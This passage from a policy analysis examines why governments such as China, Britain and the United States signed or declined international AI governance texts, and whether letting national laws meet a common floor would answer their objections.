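China's official position looks more favorable to both national law and global governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, supports UN discussions on setting up an international institution to govern AI. It also insists on national sovereignty and calls on AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they supply. China signed the Bletchley, New Delhi and first Paris texts.

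China's absence from the Call is therefore harder to explain than that of the United States, since the Call also asks UN members to consider an institution. China may have disliked the references to verification or to independent evaluators with access to its companies' models. Or it may have seen little reason to join a mostly European initiative while building its own forum. The French presidency did not list China among the countries at the November meeting, so the lack of a Chinese signature there is not evidence of a decision about the text.

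Britain gave different reasons for declining to sign the February 2025 statement. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security, according to AFP's *AIサミット声明、「国家安全保障」に非対応として英は署名せず*. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had also argued for keeping a distinctively British approach to AI regulation. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the government said it would only sign initiatives "in the UK's national interest".

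Britain did not sign the Call in September 2026 either. Its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. ChannelNews suggests that governments that stayed out may not oppose the Call in principle and may want to start their own text. This fits France's conduct well, since France produced the Paris Declaration seven weeks later.

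### Which objections national implementation would answer

Letting states meet the common floor through their own laws addresses Japan's stated concern most directly. If the floor is a required result or deadline, and states can choose different kinds of oversight, no government has to copy another's regulator. This would also have addressed the American objection in the convention talks, at least in part, because the United States wanted to decide for itself how to deal with companies.

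Letting national laws count toward a common floor helps with the complaint about bureaucracy only where a country already has a suitable law. In September 2026 the G20's innovation ministers agreed that governments should limit new AI rules to gaps in existing frameworks, according to Jiji Press' *ＡＩ開発規制を抑制＝Ｇ２０イノベーション相会議*. A common floor fits that principle, since a state whose law already meets the floor has no gap to fill. But the United States still has no federal law on frontier AI like California's or New York's, and being allowed to write its own rules offers little to an administration that regards regulation itself as the danger.

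Trump's objection to a "globalist scheme" has two parts. The first is that foreigners would write American rules. Under a common floor, they could do so only up to the minimum that the United States had accepted. The second is that an international body would have power over the United States. The recognition test gives it some, because an examiner could find that an American law fell short. Removing the examiner would deal with this objection, but then nobody could enforce the common floor. The United States already admits aviation auditors, so it could conceivably accept this kind of examination, but frontier models are more closely tied to military advantage than most of what those auditors inspect.

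Letting national laws count toward a common floor could strengthen Britain's 2025 objection. The British government wanted clearer provisions on global governance, and a text that left the important details to each state would have contained fewer of them. The White House official who called the French G7 plan vague made a similar complaint, though it may have been an excuse. Drafters could respond by making the floor exact, for example with a fixed deadline for reports, while still leaving the procedures to each state. That precision might satisfy Britain but make the United States more reluctant.

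States disagree about which forum or process to use for AI accords. Britain wants the G20, China has preferred the UN, and Japan wants to build on the Hiroshima process. Letting each country write its own detailed rules would not settle this, nor would it make the United States or China trust the other to comply. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the UN Security Council that governments could get around such disagreements by beginning with narrow agreements that every member can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. Narrowing an accord's subject might bring in more states than giving them more freedom over implementation, although the two are easy to combine.

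### Why the signatures cannot settle the question

Five of the six texts leave standards wholly or largely to national governments. The United States signed three of those five and did not sign the sixth, the Call, which leaves less to them. Six texts are too few to show a pattern, and the change of president in January 2025 explains American behaviour at least as well as the texts' terms do, since Biden's administration signed both texts it was offered and Trump's has signed one of four.

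The groups of governments involved also differed widely between accords. Britain invited a limited group to Bletchley, and the convention's negotiators were mostly European. The Call was open to every country, so its 20 countries are about 10% of the UN's 193 members. The six Paris signatories are two-thirds of the nine governments at the meeting. The Call was therefore more than three times as popular as the Paris Declaration by number of countries, but less than a sixth as popular by share. Drafters also choose their words with likely signatories in mind, so the selection problem in the treaty studies applies here too.

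The summits also changed subject. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how the 2025 summit turned from safety, which had dominated the meetings in Britain and Seoul, to the adoption of AI. A government that signed in 2023 and refused in 2025 was therefore deciding on a different proposal.

The most serious difficulty is that these accords impose hardly any binding duties. Letting national law count toward a common floor attracts a state only if proving that its law qualifies is easier than replacing it. A political declaration requires neither, whatever its wording, so the option saves the state no work. Governments deciding whether to sign one weigh how it looks, who wrote it and what it might lead to.

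The convention is the exception because ratifying it creates real duties. Governments' declarations under it on private companies could eventually provide better evidence. If several governments that had opposed covering companies ratified the treaty, chose "other appropriate measures" and then imposed real obligations on their developers, that would support national implementation. If they chose that option and changed nothing, the treaty would have gained members by requiring less of them.
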